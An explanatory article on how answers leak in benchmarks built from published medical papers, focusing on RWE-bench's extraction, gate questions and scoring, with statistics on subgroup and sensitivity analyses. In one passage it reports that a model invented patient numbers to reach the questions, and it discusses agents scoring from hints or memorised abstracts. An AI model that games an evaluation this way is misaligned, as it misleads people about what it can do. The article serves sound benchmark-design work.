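# Data leakage in benchmarks that language models extract from published papers, and the separation of primary from secondary results

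## What does leakage mean in a benchmark made from published papers?

A benchmark is a standard test for measuring and comparing AI systems. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) defines it as a dataset of inputs and desired outputs for a specific task, and a method of assessing performance. Many benchmarks test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs produce text by predicting which words come next.

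Leakage is information in a benchmark's own material that lets a model answer a question without doing the work under test. Experts need a lot of time to write good test questions by hand, so some benchmark builders have a language model extract results from published studies and turn them into questions, with the published result as the correct answer. This yields questions about real research, but the results of one study depend on one another and appear in several places in the paper. A question about one result can therefore easily include enough information to answer it.

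### From a paper to a test question

Benchmark builders first choose papers, and for a test of data analysis they want studies whose data other people can obtain, because the model being tested will need the data too. For example, *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces RWE-bench, a benchmark made from studies of a single hospital database. Builders then have a language model extract the results from each paper, or only from its abstract, and write questions about them, usually with people checking its work.

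The system under test is often an agent, a language model that can run code, query databases and use other tools over many steps. It receives the questions, access to the data and, in some benchmarks, the protocol text, which is the paper's background and methods without the results.

When the agent finishes, a scoring program compares its answers with the paper's. The comparison needs some tolerance, since two competent analysts rarely get identical numbers. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) accepts a numerical answer if it falls inside the paper's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that the paper's data support. The program scores agreement with the paper, even if the paper is wrong, so an agent that chooses a different but defensible method can lose the point.

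### An invented study

Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug helps patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Using intensive care records, they compare 2,000 patients who received the drug on their first day with 2,000 similar patients who did not. Within 28 days, 300 of the treated patients died (15%), as did 400 of the untreated patients (20%). Dividing 15% by 20% gives a risk ratio of 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.86. The whole interval is below 1, so the researchers conclude that 28-day mortality was lower with the drug. This is the primary result, the one that answers the study's main question.

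Like most medical papers, this one also reports results beyond its main comparison. Among patients over 65, mortality was 21% with the drug and 27% without it, a risk ratio of 0.78. This is a subgroup analysis, which repeats the main comparison within one part of the study population. The paper also addresses patients who died before anyone had time to give them the drug. These deaths fall mostly in the untreated group and make the drug look better than it is, so the paper excludes everyone who died on the first day and recalculates the risk ratio, which is then 0.81. This is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the comparison under different assumptions or methods to see whether the result holds. The paper also mentions that treated patients left intensive care a day earlier. Subgroup analyses, sensitivity analyses and other less central findings are secondary results, which RWE-bench labels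 "additional results".

A builder could turn the primary result into the following item, an item being one benchmark question with its correct answer.

> Compared with similar patients who did not receive the drug, what was the 28-day mortality of patients who did?
>
> A. Lower
>
> B. Higher
>
> C. Not clearly different

The names for the parts of a multiple-choice item come from educational testing. *Introduction to concept inventories for medical physics education* divides an item into the stem, which is the question, the key, which is the correct answer (here A), and the distractors, which are the incorrect answers (B and C). Builders also make items without options by blanking out the numbers in a sentence about a result, such as "The risk ratio for death within 28 days was ___." To complete this masked sentence, the model has to supply 0.75 or a number close enough to it.

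### Five ways for the answer to escape

The agent is meant to reach option A by selecting the right patients from the 4,000 records, comparing the deaths and reading off the direction of the difference. But it could also reach option A without using the records in at least five ways, which call for different remedies. One popular remedy, leaving secondary results out of the benchmark, addresses fewer of the five than one might expect.

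**An item's own wording can give away the answer.** If the builder had written "By how much did the drug reduce 28-day mortality?", nobody would need data to know the direction. The options can also give away the answer. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions items* describes grammatical cues, where a distractor does not fit the stem, and logical cues, where some of the options cover every possibility and a shrewd student can discard the rest. Adding "D. A longer stay in intensive care" to the item above would create a logical cue, because A, B and C already cover every possible effect on mortality.

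Benchmark builders can borrow much of this advice from human exams, but not all of it. NBME (2021), a US organisation that develops medical exams, recommends in its item-writing guide that test-takers should usually be able to answer from the stem alone, with the options covered. This makes sense for an exam of medical knowledge, because students are supposed to know the material already. An item that tests data analysis should instead be answerable from the stem and the data together, but not from the stem alone.

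Leaving out secondary results does not prevent a question's wording from leaking the answer. The stem containing "reduce" is about the primary result, and it would leak the answer even if it were the only item from the paper.

Even if an item's wording is fine, another item from the same paper can leak its answer. Suppose the benchmark also contains this masked sentence: "Among patients over 65, 28-day mortality was lower with the drug, with a risk ratio of ___." A model that receives both items can make a very good guess at the direction of the main result. If it also sees the subgroup's risk ratio, it can copy that number. The 0.78 for older patients and the 0.81 from the sensitivity analysis both lie between 0.65 and 0.86, so either would pass as an answer to the main question under the *BioStudyBench* scoring rule.

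Test developers call such pairs enemy items. *What are enemy items?* describes them as two questions that should not appear on the same test form, and one possible reason is that one gives away the answer to the other. The obvious solution is to put them on separate forms. Another is to control the order in which test-takers see them. NBME has used an item format in which test-takers work through a short set of questions and cannot return to those they have already seen.

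Excluding secondary results directly addresses this route. If the benchmark has no item on older patients, the model cannot use one to help answer the main item. The protection is incomplete, because two primary results can overlap (deaths within 28 days and within 60 days, say), and an item that states the number of deaths in each group lets anyone calculate 0.75. The problem also arises only if the model sees both items, so a builder who runs every item in a separate session with no memory of the others could keep the subgroup item without harming the main one.

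An agent that is to repeat an analysis needs to know what the researchers did, so the benchmark's builder gives it a protocol text taken from the paper's introduction and methods. These sections can reveal results, because the researchers did not write them for use in a test. For example, a methods section might contain the sentence "Because mortality was lower in treated patients, we also examined the dose", which gives away the answer to an item comparing mortality in treated and untreated patients. Builders therefore have to search the protocol text for results and remove them.

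Excluding secondary results can remove only some of these leaks. The sentence about the dose states the primary result, so the exclusion does not remove it. A sentence such as "Since the benefit persisted in patients over 65, we did not divide the sample further by age" reports a subgroup analysis, which is a secondary result. The exclusion removes this sentence only if the builder applies it to the background text as well as to the questions. If the builder deletes only the subgroup question, the agent can still infer from the sentence that the drug group did better.

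**Training data.** Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, which may well include a freely available paper. The model may then be able to produce 0.75 from memory, without using the patient records. The benchmark items can also end up in training data once somebody has posted them online. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) deals with this second case.

*LessLeak-Bench* (2025), which concerns benchmarks for software engineering, distinguishes two kinds of overlap with the training data. In an exact match the test sample itself is there. In a semantic match the training data contain something equivalent in meaning. The distinction matters for benchmarks made from papers, because a builder can keep the items secret and still have a problem. The wording of the sepsis item may be brand new, but its answer comes from an abstract that was public before the benchmark existed.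 Leaving out secondary results is no help, since the abstract still contains the main finding. (A model may also guess a result that it has never encountered, from prior knowledge of medicine, which is a separate difficulty.)

An agent with web access can look up the source paper during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grade what the agent may find by severity. In the mildest case, the search returns web addresses related to the benchmark, such as a page on a data-hosting site with the benchmark's name in it. A more serious case is a document that contains the question's exact phrasing or specific context but not the correct answer. Their example is the original article the question was based on. In the worst case, the agent retrieves the question and its answer together.

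For a benchmark made from results, the original article is a greater leakage risk than this grading suggests. The builder took the answer from that article, so an agent that finds the sepsis paper also finds the answer, 0.75, even if the benchmark item itself is not on any website. Leaving results out of the benchmark doesn't prevent this, because the paper online is still complete. Restricting the agent's tools helps, for instance by blocking the paper or switching off web search.

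### Leakage and contamination

Researchers do not agree on terminology. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition of contamination. *LessLeak-Bench* treats "data leakage" and "data contamination" as two names for the unintentional inclusion of evaluation data when developers build a model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* likewise uses "leak" for test examples that have entered training.

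*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as any issue or structure in the construction of evaluation data that lets a model "cheat" by using information it should not have. The paper uses contamination for the special case in which the test data appear in the training data. Many of its examples of leakage come from machine-learning competitions and do not depend on contamination. In one set of medical images, someone had drawn a circle by hand around a worrying skin lesion, so a program could learn to detect the circle without learning anything about skin.

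For benchmarks made from papers, it is more useful to distinguish leakage from contamination by where the information is. Leakage is in the benchmark's own material: the question stem and options, the other items, and the protocol text. Contamination is in the model, because its training data included the source paper or the benchmark. Retrieval fits neither description well, since the information is on the web and reaches the agent only during the test. Wang and colleagues call this "search-time contamination", which at least distinguishes it from the training-data problem.

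The distinction matters in practice because leakage is a property of the benchmark, whereas contamination depends on both the benchmark and the model. The stem with "reduce" leaks to every model that receives it. Anyone with access to the items can find the flaw by reading them, and the builder can fix it by rewriting the sentence. The sepsis paper may have been in one model's training data but not another's, and outsiders usually cannot check. Rewriting the item does not change what a model was trained on. The builder can only choose papers that are newer than the model, and those papers will soon be older than the latest models.

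### What a leaked score measures

If a model picks option A, the scoring program marks it correct whether the model analysed data from 4,000 patients, inferred the answer from the word "reduce" in the stem, or recalled an abstract from its training data. If enough items have this problem, the score measures reading or recall, but the people who publish it report it as a measure of the ability to analyse data.

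*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which Hamin and Edelman wrote for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution to a task. They object that a model can then score higher without getting any better at the skill being tested, which makes the score a worse guide for decisions about real-world use. For example, a hospital might want an agent to analyse its own unpublished records. Nobody has written a paper about those records, so the agent can't remember an abstract or pick up hints from the wording of a question. It would have to do the analysis itself, which it may not have done on the benchmark if it earned its score from hints.

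The same information can therefore be a leak in one benchmark and legitimate in another. Finding the sepsis paper is the task in a test of literature search, and the sentence about older patients belongs in the text of a reading comprehension test. That sentence becomes a leak only when someone presents the score as evidence that a model can analyze data.

How much a leak distorts the score also depends on the form of the item. Knowing the direction of the effect is enough to answer the multiple-choice question about mortality, but for the fill-in-the-blank question about the risk ratio, the direction alone only narrows the guess to numbers below 1. Leaks mostly raise scores, so a high score on a leaky benchmark could come from good analysis or from the hints, while a low score still shows that the model failed even with the hints available.

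## How does RWE-bench turn a paper into questions?

RWE-bench tests whether an agent can repeat a published observational study using raw hospital records. In an observational study, researchers analyse what happened to patients in ordinary care, without assigning the treatments. Findings from such data are called real-world evidence (RWE). Each of the 162 tasks comes from one paper, and the agent receives a protocol text, the database and the questions.

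All 162 papers use MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers almost 300,000 patients who came to the emergency department or intensive care between 2008 and 2019. Li and colleagues needed a database that outsiders can access and that already has many published studies with well-described methods, and they found few alternatives.

### From 1,374 records to 162 tasks

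The builders searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for articles that mention MIMIC-IV and a term for an observational design. The search covered papers up to August 2025 and returned 1,374 records. To qualify, a paper had to be open access, have a cohort, case-control or cross-sectional design, and use version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV. The version matters because a correct analysis of a different release could give different numbers. The paper also had to produce medical evidence, which ruled out reviews and papers that only develop a prediction model.

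About one in eight papers (165) met these criteria. Three were later excluded because they had no ratio or p-value to score. Of the 162 that remained, 31 concern sepsis, the most common condition in the benchmark.

GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, helped with the processing, and people checked its output. For example, a language model picked out the passages relevant to which database version a study had used, and a person confirmed the answer.

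### Protocol from the body, results from the abstract

Most of the papers follow STROBE, an international guideline for reporting observational studies, so they describe their methods separately from their results. Li and colleagues use this separation to limit leakage. They build the protocol text from the introduction and methods, and take the results only from the abstract.

A language model condenses the introduction into a background and an objective. A person reads the methods section and removes or masks any text that could plausibly reveal a result, but leaves the section mostly as published. The builders also cut irrelevant details, such as approval numbers, and add information the agent will need, such as a formula that the paper leaves out.

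One of the protocols concerns patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A placeholder replaces the final number of patients in the study, but an earlier sentence still gives the number who had the condition before exclusions, 12,255. An agent can't infer the study's findings from this number, but can use it to check the first step of its own patient selection.

The model reads the abstract and extracts every sentence that contains numerical findings. It rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense on its own, replaces the numbers with blanks and stores the numbers separately as the correct answers. Every blank counts as a question. Numbers that belong together, such as a risk ratio and its confidence interval, stay in the same sentence, while results for different outcomes are supposed to go into separate sentences.

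The model's instructions include a worked example from a real abstract. *Early combination of albumin with crystalloids administration might be beneficial* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) studied sepsis patients who received either crystalloids alone (salt solutions given into a vein) or crystalloids with albumin, a blood protein, within 24 hours. One masked sentence, about the albumin group's increased survival over 28 days, has four blanks: the number of extra days (3.39), the two ends of the confidence interval (2.53 and 4.25) and the limit for the p-value (0.001). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

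Using only the abstract also leaves fewer results to sort. An abstract has room for a few headline numbers, while the full text may contain whole tables of subgroup and sensitivity analyses, so many secondary results never reach the sorting step.

### Three safeguards against leakage

As a first safeguard, the model labels each extracted result as a baseline characteristic, a primary result, or an additional result. Baseline characteristics describe the study population or the groups within it. Primary results are the study's main findings, including "outcome statistics, effect sizes, and their confidence intervals or p-values". Additional results are the remaining findings, such as subgroup analyses, and RWE-bench excludes them "because they often depend on primary results".

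In the albumin example, the sizes of the two groups (6,597 and 920 patients) are baseline characteristics, and the 3.39 extra days of survival are a primary result. The third extracted sentence, on length of stay in intensive care and 28-day mortality, is labelled "additional", even though 28-day mortality is the outcome Zhou and colleagues set out to study. A benchmark that followed this example would include a question about the extra days but not about the death rates.

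The exclusion applies to the sentences from the abstract. If the methods section mentions what happened in a subgroup, that text stays in the protocol unless somebody notices it. The second safeguard is meant to help catch such text. A language model receives the protocol without the database and tries to fill in the blanks. If it succeeds, the protocol may contain the answer, and a person corrects the text where necessary. Li and colleagues performed this step twice, but they do not explain whether the second attempt repeated the first or checked that the corrections had worked.

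The third safeguard controls when the agent sees the masked sentences. The one about albumin states that survival increased, so an agent that saw it at the start would know the direction of the effect before opening the database. For each primary result in RWE-bench, the agent must therefore first answer a gate question, which is a multiple-choice question about the qualitative finding, such as whether a treatment was associated with higher or lower mortality. The agent sees the masked sentence only if it picks the correct option. It can submit only one answer to each question, so it cannot try the options in turn.

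A language model writes the gate questions from the paper's conclusions, under these rules:

- The stem must have neutral wording, so that nobody can infer the answer without analysing the results.
- The question must not contain numerical results such as odds ratios, percentages or p-values. It may describe only directions or categories ("higher vs. lower").
- The conditions in the original conclusion, such as the patient group or a cut-off value, must stay exactly as they are.
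- There must be three or four mutually exclusive options, and only one may match the paper's conclusion.

One sample question is how low blood albumin was associated with death in intensive care and death in hospital. This wording presupposes some association. The options are a lower risk of both, a higher risk of both, no independent correlation with either, and a lower risk of death in intensive care but a higher risk of death in hospital. People reviewed all the gate questions and revised some, most often because the options were too specific or restrictive.

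A gate keeps a masked sentence from giving away the answer to its own question, but it does less to keep one primary result from giving away another in the same paper. The benchmark has 366 gate questions, an average of 2.3 per task, and an agent can submit its answers one at a time. An agent that passes a gate knows its answer was correct and can use it to guess the answer to an overlapping question. For example, it can use mortality at 28 days to guess mortality at 60 days.

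### How the scoring works

RWE-bench checks whether the agent's numbers lead to the same conclusion as the paper's, even if the numbers themselves differ. This criterion comes from research that compares observational studies with randomised trials. *Using real-world data for supporting regulatory decision making* calls it regulatory agreement and defines it as reproducing the direction and statistical significance of the trial's finding.

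In RWE-bench, the paper's finding takes the place of the trial's. Let r be the ratio in the paper and [l, u] its 95% confidence interval, and let r̂ and [l̂, û] be the agent's values. The score for an effect is then:

> RA = 1 if (r̂ − 1)(r − 1) > 0 and (1 ∈ [l̂, û] ⇔ 1 ∈ [l, u])
>
> RA = 0 otherwise

A ratio of 1 means no effect. The product in the first condition is positive only if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. The second condition holds if both intervals include 1 or neither does.

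The invented sepsis study had a risk ratio of 0.75, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.86. Suppose one agent mistakenly includes tens of thousands of patients without sepsis and gets 0.95, with an interval from 0.91 to 0.99. It scores 1 because its ratio is below 1 and its interval excludes 1. A second agent selects nearly the right patients but loses some through a coding error, and gets 0.80, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.03. It scores 0 because its interval includes 1, although its estimate is much closer to the paper's.

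Stricter criteria exist. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* lists four from RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that set criteria for agreement between database studies and trials. One of them, estimate agreement, requires the new estimate to fall inside the original confidence interval, the same rule that *BioStudyBench* uses. It would reverse both verdicts, failing the agent with 0.95 and passing the one with 0.80. Another criterion divides the difference between the two estimates by their combined uncertainty and requires a result below 1.96. On the logarithmic scale this comes to about 3.2 for the first agent and 0.4 for the second, so the verdicts are again the reverse of RWE-bench's. (The formula assumes two separate sets of patients, so it suits a comparison with a trial better than a repeat of the same study.)

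Leniency about the numbers is arguably justified, because published methods are often ambiguous. For example, the atrial fibrillation protocol excludes patients with "malignant cancer", and the models disagreed about whether this covers someone with a history of breast cancer. Both readings are defensible, and they will give slightly different numbers. But the rule is oddly strict about findings of no effect. If the paper reports a ratio of 1.02 and the agent gets 0.98, both with intervals that comfortably include 1, the agent fails for getting the direction wrong, even though neither analysis found an effect.

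The agent's p-value must fall on the same side of 0.05 as the paper's. If the paper reports 0.04, an agent that reports 0.001 passes and one that reports 0.06 fails. The scoring does not directly compare counts, averages or percentages with the paper's. When these belong to a primary result, only the gate question tests them.

Only the direction and significance of an answer count, so the blanks add little to the test. An agent that has passed a gate already knows the direction, and the masked sentence often makes clear that the result was significant. The agent could then pass with almost any plausible numbers. The gate question is therefore the main obstacle, and the benchmark depends heavily on how well the builders wrote it.

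An agent succeeds at a task only if it answers every gate question correctly and all its ratios and p-values agree with the paper's in the sense above. The benchmark has 366 gate questions, 313 ratios and 342 p-values, or about six answers per task on average. Excluding additional results reduces leakage, and it probably also raises the success rate because it makes tasks shorter.

### Scores of models from 2025

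Li and colleagues tested six models in three scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its code and manages its memory. Agents attempted each task three times, with at most 100 steps and two hours per attempt. The highest scores came from RWEAgent, a scaffold that the builders had adapted for this kind of work:

| Model in RWEAgent | Gate questions correct | Effects in agreement | P-values in agreement | Tasks successful |
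| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.2% | 60.3% | 55.7% | 39.9% |
| o4-mini | 66.4% | 51.4% | 48.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.9% | 47.0% | 45.4% | 30.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 61.9% | 49.3% | 47.0% | 30.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.0% | 48.9% | 46.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18.8% | 10.9% | 11.5% | 6.2% |

Scores for effects and p-values are lower than scores for gate questions partly because an agent that fails a gate question is never shown the blanks that depend on it.

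The success rates are higher than they would be if the answers within a task were independent. An agent with a 60% chance of getting each of six answers right would complete the whole task about 5% of the time (0.6⁶), whereas Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.9% of tasks. Tasks vary in length, and the gates tie some answers together by design, but correct answers do cluster in the same tasks. This makes sense because all the analyses in a study start from the same selection of patients. An agent that selects them correctly has a good chance on every question, but a mistake in the selection may make every answer wrong.

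Tasks with more scored answers were harder. The best success rate was 22.9% on the 32 tasks with at least nine scored answers, which the builders released as a separate hard version.

Some models' scores depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 30.9% of tasks in RWEAgent, 10.3% in a scaffold called MLAB and 1.2% in OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent. In OpenHands it often submitted its first answer, asked whether it should continue and then ended the session, so a low score can reflect how a model behaves in a scaffold more than its skill in medical statistics.

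RWE-bench also includes a partial check on whether agents did the analysis. Before submitting answers, an agent must save a table of the patients it has selected. For one run of each RWEAgent task, the builders first removed obviously invalid tables, such as empty ones. They then had GPT-5 compare up to 100 patients per table with the study's eligibility criteria, and rejected the table if more than 80% of those patients did not belong in the study. Qwen3-30B-A3B produced 88 invalid tables, 27 of which contained patient numbers it had invented to get to the questions.

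For most agents, discounting the rejected tables lowered the success rate by only two or three percentage points. This suggests that few successes came from agents that had selected wildly wrong patients. But the check is lenient. A table passes even if three quarters of its patients are ineligible, and the check cannot detect eligible patients that the agent left out. An agent could also select the right patients and then take the answer from a hint in the question.

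These scores are for 2025 models, and the best agents have improved a lot since then. *TrialAgentBench* (Clifton, 2026) tested 24 models on simulated clinical trials, where the true treatment effect is known. Over the prior year, the best model's score fell from 19% above a reference analysis to 3.5% above it (lower is better), and the share of tasks with serious misses fell from 15% to 1%.

In *M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini had to calculate standard clinical variables, such as organ failure scores, mostly from MIMIC-IV, a messy hospital database. Only 13 of 280 runs passed every check against the reference version, and 25 of 280 did when the agents also had detailed instructions for the calculation. RWE-bench is easier in this respect, because its database includes ready-made tables of derived variables and its scoring accepts different numbers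 that support the same conclusion. A current model would probably do much better on RWE-bench than 39.9%, but these two benchmarks are too different from it to show how much better.

### Missing figures

Li and colleagues do not report how many results they excluded as additional, which could be a few sentences or half of what the model extracted. They also do not report how often a model could fill in the blanks from the protocol text, how many protocols they corrected, or how many gate questions they rewrote. These numbers would help readers judge how much leakage remains. For example, if reviewers had to rewrite 40% of the gate questions, they probably missed some others. If they rewrote only 2%, the model may have written good questions, or the reviewers may not have been very strict.

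The paper also gives no figure for agreement between reviewers on either the sorting or the questions. It mentions two medical graduate students, but they labeled patients to test the GPT-5 check.

RWE-bench also lacks a no-data baseline, in which a model answers the questions without the database, and an options-only test, in which a model sees the answer options without the stem. The only comparison available for the 71.2% on gate questions is random guessing, which would get between a quarter and a third of them right. A model with good medical knowledge could do better than that without looking at any patient records. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MIMIC is common in training data and that this may inflate scores, but they reply that clear differences between models remain and that overall performance is still poor. Both points are true, but neither shows how much of a model's score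 comes from the analysis.

Anyone with the benchmark's items could run these two tests, but the paper is unclear about whether the items are public. The abstract gives a GitHub address where code and data "are available", while according to an appendix, they will be released "upon acceptance". In October 2026, Ill and colleagues still cited RWE-bench as a preprint.

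## Why can a subgroup or sensitivity analysis give away the main result?

RWE-bench excludes additional results because they often depend on the primary ones, but Li and colleagues do not measure how strongly. The results are related because researchers calculate them all from the same group of patients, so one result gives some information about the others. The amount of information depends mainly on how many patients two analyses share, and sometimes on how the paper words its findings.

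### Subgroups add up to the whole

The relation is easiest to see with raw death rates. In the invented sepsis study, mortality was 15% with the drug and 20% without it. Among patients over 65, it was 21% and 27%. If half the patients in each treatment group were over 65, each overall rate is the average of the two age groups' rates, so mortality among the younger patients must have been 9% and 13%. Conversely, a benchmark that states the death rates for both age groups gives away the main result.

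Most papers report ratios that the researchers have adjusted for differences between the treatment groups, and adjusted ratios do not add up exactly. But if two subgroups make up the whole sample, the overall effect is close to their precision-weighted mean, an average that gives more weight to the more precise estimate. The calculation uses the logarithms of the ratios, so that no effect is 0 and a halving is as far from it as a doubling. Let b₁ and b₂ be the two log ratios, and s₁ and s₂ their standard errors, which measure how far off the estimates are likely to be by chance. The overall log ratio b and its standard error s are then approximately:

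> b = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂) / (w₁ + w₂), where w₁ = 1/s₁² and w₂ = 1/s₂²
>
> s = 1 / √(w₁ + w₂)

A hazard ratio compares how fast patients die in two groups, and values below 1 favour the treatment. Suppose a study reports log hazard ratios of −0.30 for men (standard error 0.10) and −0.10 for women (standard error 0.15). Weighting each by the inverse square of its standard error (100 and 44.4) gives an overall log ratio of −0.24 with a standard error of 0.083, or a hazard ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.93). An agent could submit these numbers as the main result without opening the database. The paper's own figures would differ a little, for example because the researchers fitted a separate model in each subgroup, but RWE-bench checks only direction and significance.

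A single subgroup gives the agent less information, especially if the subgroup is small. The men carry 69% of the weight, and the women's hazard ratio would have to be at least 1.96 for the overall hazard ratio to reach 1, so the men's result alone makes an overall benefit very likely. The women's result is much weaker evidence, because a hazard ratio of about 1.05 in men would cancel it.

However, even a small subgroup's estimate is correlated with the overall estimate. The correlation between their chance errors is the square root of the subgroup's share of the weight. That is 0.83 for the men and 0.55 for the women, and it would still be 0.5 for a subgroup with only a quarter of the weight.

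### Sensitivity analyses ask the same question again

A sensitivity analysis usually has even more in common with the main analysis, because researchers typically change one choice and leave the rest alone. EQUATOR Network's *12e. Statistical methods*, part of the guidance on the STROBE reporting standard, lists choices they might vary, such as who is eligible, how they define the outcome and how they handle missing data.

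In the sepsis study, the sensitivity analysis excluded everyone who died on the first day. If 10 treated and 50 untreated patients died that day, the analysis still included 3,940 of the original 4,000 patients, and the risk ratio moved only from 0.75 to 0.81.

A sensitivity analysis has to be capable of contradicting the main result, or there would be no reason to run it. How much it gives away depends on how often it does so. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows the size of the effect. Suppose that 60% of studies like this one have a significant main result, and that a sensitivity analysis agrees with the main analysis about significance 90% of the time, whichever way the main analysis came out. If a model sees one significant sensitivity result, the probability that the main result is significant becomes:

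> (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93

The model has gone from 60% to 93% without analysing anything. With 75% agreement it would reach 82%, and with 50% agreement it would stay at 60%, because the sensitivity result would give no information about the main one. A second significant sensitivity result would raise 93% to 99% if it were independent evidence, but the two sensitivity analyses also share patients with each other, so the real gain is smaller.

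### Wording that presupposes the main result

A sentence can give away the main result even when the builder has removed every number. The instructions that Li and colleagues gave to their question-writing model include two sample conclusions from a study of low blood albumin. In the one for all patients, low albumin was associated with a higher risk of death in intensive care (odds ratio 1.20, interval 1.07 to 1.36) and in hospital (1.51, 1.37 to 1.66). In the one for patients with cirrhosis, a severe scarring of the liver, the association with mortality "was diminished", with odds ratios of 1.16 (0.91 to 1.49) in intensive care and 1.21 (1.00 to 1.48) in hospital.

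Saying that an association is diminished in one group presupposes that it exists elsewhere. The cirrhosis sentence therefore rules out "no independent correlation", one of the four options in the sample question about all patients, even with blanks in place of the numbers. It doesn't reveal the direction of the correlation, but a model that has learned that low albumin is common in severe illness will probably select the correct one.

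The wording gives away more than the numbers in this case. Both intervals for cirrhosis include 1, so a model that saw only the numbers might conclude that low albumin had no clear association with death in the whole sample either, and get the main question wrong. "Was diminished" would correct the mistake. (For death in intensive care, the word is also a stretch. The odds ratio hardly changed, from 1.20 to 1.16, and the interval became wider, as one would expect with fewer patients.)

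The sample question asks neutrally what the results indicated about the association among patients with cirrhosis, and it no longer includes the word "diminished". But the masked sentence comes from the abstract and could still contain that word. An agent that answered the cirrhosis question correctly would then see the masked sentence and could use it to answer the question about all patients.

RWE-bench's exclusion rule is supposed to prevent this, because the cirrhosis result is a subgroup analysis. So it is odd that the builders used that result as an example in these instructions, which they otherwise applied only to primary results.

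"Diminished" is one of many such words. Authors write that a benefit "persisted", "remained significant" or "was attenuated", because readers want to know how an additional result compares with the main one. Rewriting a sentence to make sense on its own can make the leak worse. Suppose an abstract contains the sentence, "This persisted in patients over 65." The model is instructed to avoid references to earlier text during extraction, so it might write, "The lower mortality with the drug persisted in patients over 65," which states the finding that the original sentence only implied.

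### How often sensitivity analyses agree with the main result

The 90% in the Bayes example is invented, and the best available evidence suggests that real agreement is lower. *Evaluating the agreement between sensitivity and primary analyses in observational studies* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 256 studies of drug treatments from core clinical journals. Like the studies in RWE-bench, they all used routinely collected health data. Of these, 152 included sensitivity analyses, with a median of three, and 131 reported the results clearly. In 71 of those 131 (54%), the sensitivity and primary analyses differed significantly, and the average difference in effect size was 24%.

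But that figure counts studies, and a study with more sensitivity analyses has more chances to produce a discrepancy. The 71 studies contained 145 inconsistent sensitivity analyses. If the 131 studies averaged four analyses each, which is a guess based on the median of three and a long upper tail, about 28% of the analyses were inconsistent.

A different effect size can also support the same conclusion. Changing the sepsis study's risk ratio of 0.75 by 24% gives 0.57 or 0.93, both still below 1. But if the estimate is 0.93 and equally precise, the interval runs from about 0.81 to 1.07, and the result is no longer significant. A sensitivity analysis that is off by this much still reveals the direction of the main result, but could mislead a model about its significance.

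*Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials* provides a second, smaller estimate. In these trials, researchers compare treated patients with people from outside the trial, such as patients in an existing database. Only 32 of the trials included a sensitivity analysis of the primary outcome. Thirty of them presented the results, which were inconsistent with the primary analysis in eight trials. The most common method was to construct several control groups, which changes the data more than dropping 60 patients out of 4,000.

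In both estimates, agreement is a little under 75%. In the Bayes example, agreement at that level would raise the probability of a significant main result from 60% to about 80%. This is less than 93% but would still be a substantial advantage on a benchmark where the best agent answered 71.2% of the gate questions correctly.

The authors' descriptions of these analyses probably reveal more about the main result than the numbers do. Only nine of the 71 studies with discrepancies discussed what these might mean. The other 62 either suggested no impact or did not mention any difference. A sentence such as "the association was robust in sensitivity analyses" is therefore a good guide to the authors' main conclusion, even if some of the sensitivity results don't support it. Because the benchmark scores agreement with that conclusion, a model can answer correctly from such a sentence alone.

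### How often subgroups agree with the main result

Most of the evidence on subgroups comes from randomised trials. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues, 2016) reviews calculations for the case where a treatment works equally well in everyone. With two subgroups, both estimates favour the treatment at least 75% of the time, but both are statistically significant only 7% to 25% of the time.

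Another calculation uses trials with a significant overall benefit and divides the patients into thirds by several characteristics. The chance that at least one subgroup shows an effect in the opposite direction is about 12% with six subgroups and 27% with fifteen. That is roughly 2% per subgroup, so the effect in a single subgroup of that size would almost always be in the same direction as the main result.

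Significance is less reliable because a subgroup has fewer patients. Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, simulated trials in which the treatment effect was the same in every subgroup. Testing each subgroup separately still suggested a difference between them in 7% to 66% of cases, depending on whether the treatment had an effect overall. Most often, the effect was significant in one subgroup but not in the other. A test of interaction, which compares the subgroups' effects directly, wrongly found a difference in only 5% of cases. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, therefore advises readers to ask whether the subgroups' effects differ, not whether the effect in one subgroup is significant.

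This means a significant subgroup result reveals more about the main result than a non-significant one does. Suppose a subgroup result is significant in half the studies with a significant main result and in 5% of the others. If 60% of main results are significant, the subgroup and main results agree about significance in only 68% of studies. But a significant subgroup result raises the probability of a significant main result from 60% to 94%, while a non-significant one lowers it only to 44%. The overall rate of agreement can therefore understate how much a subgroup item gives away.

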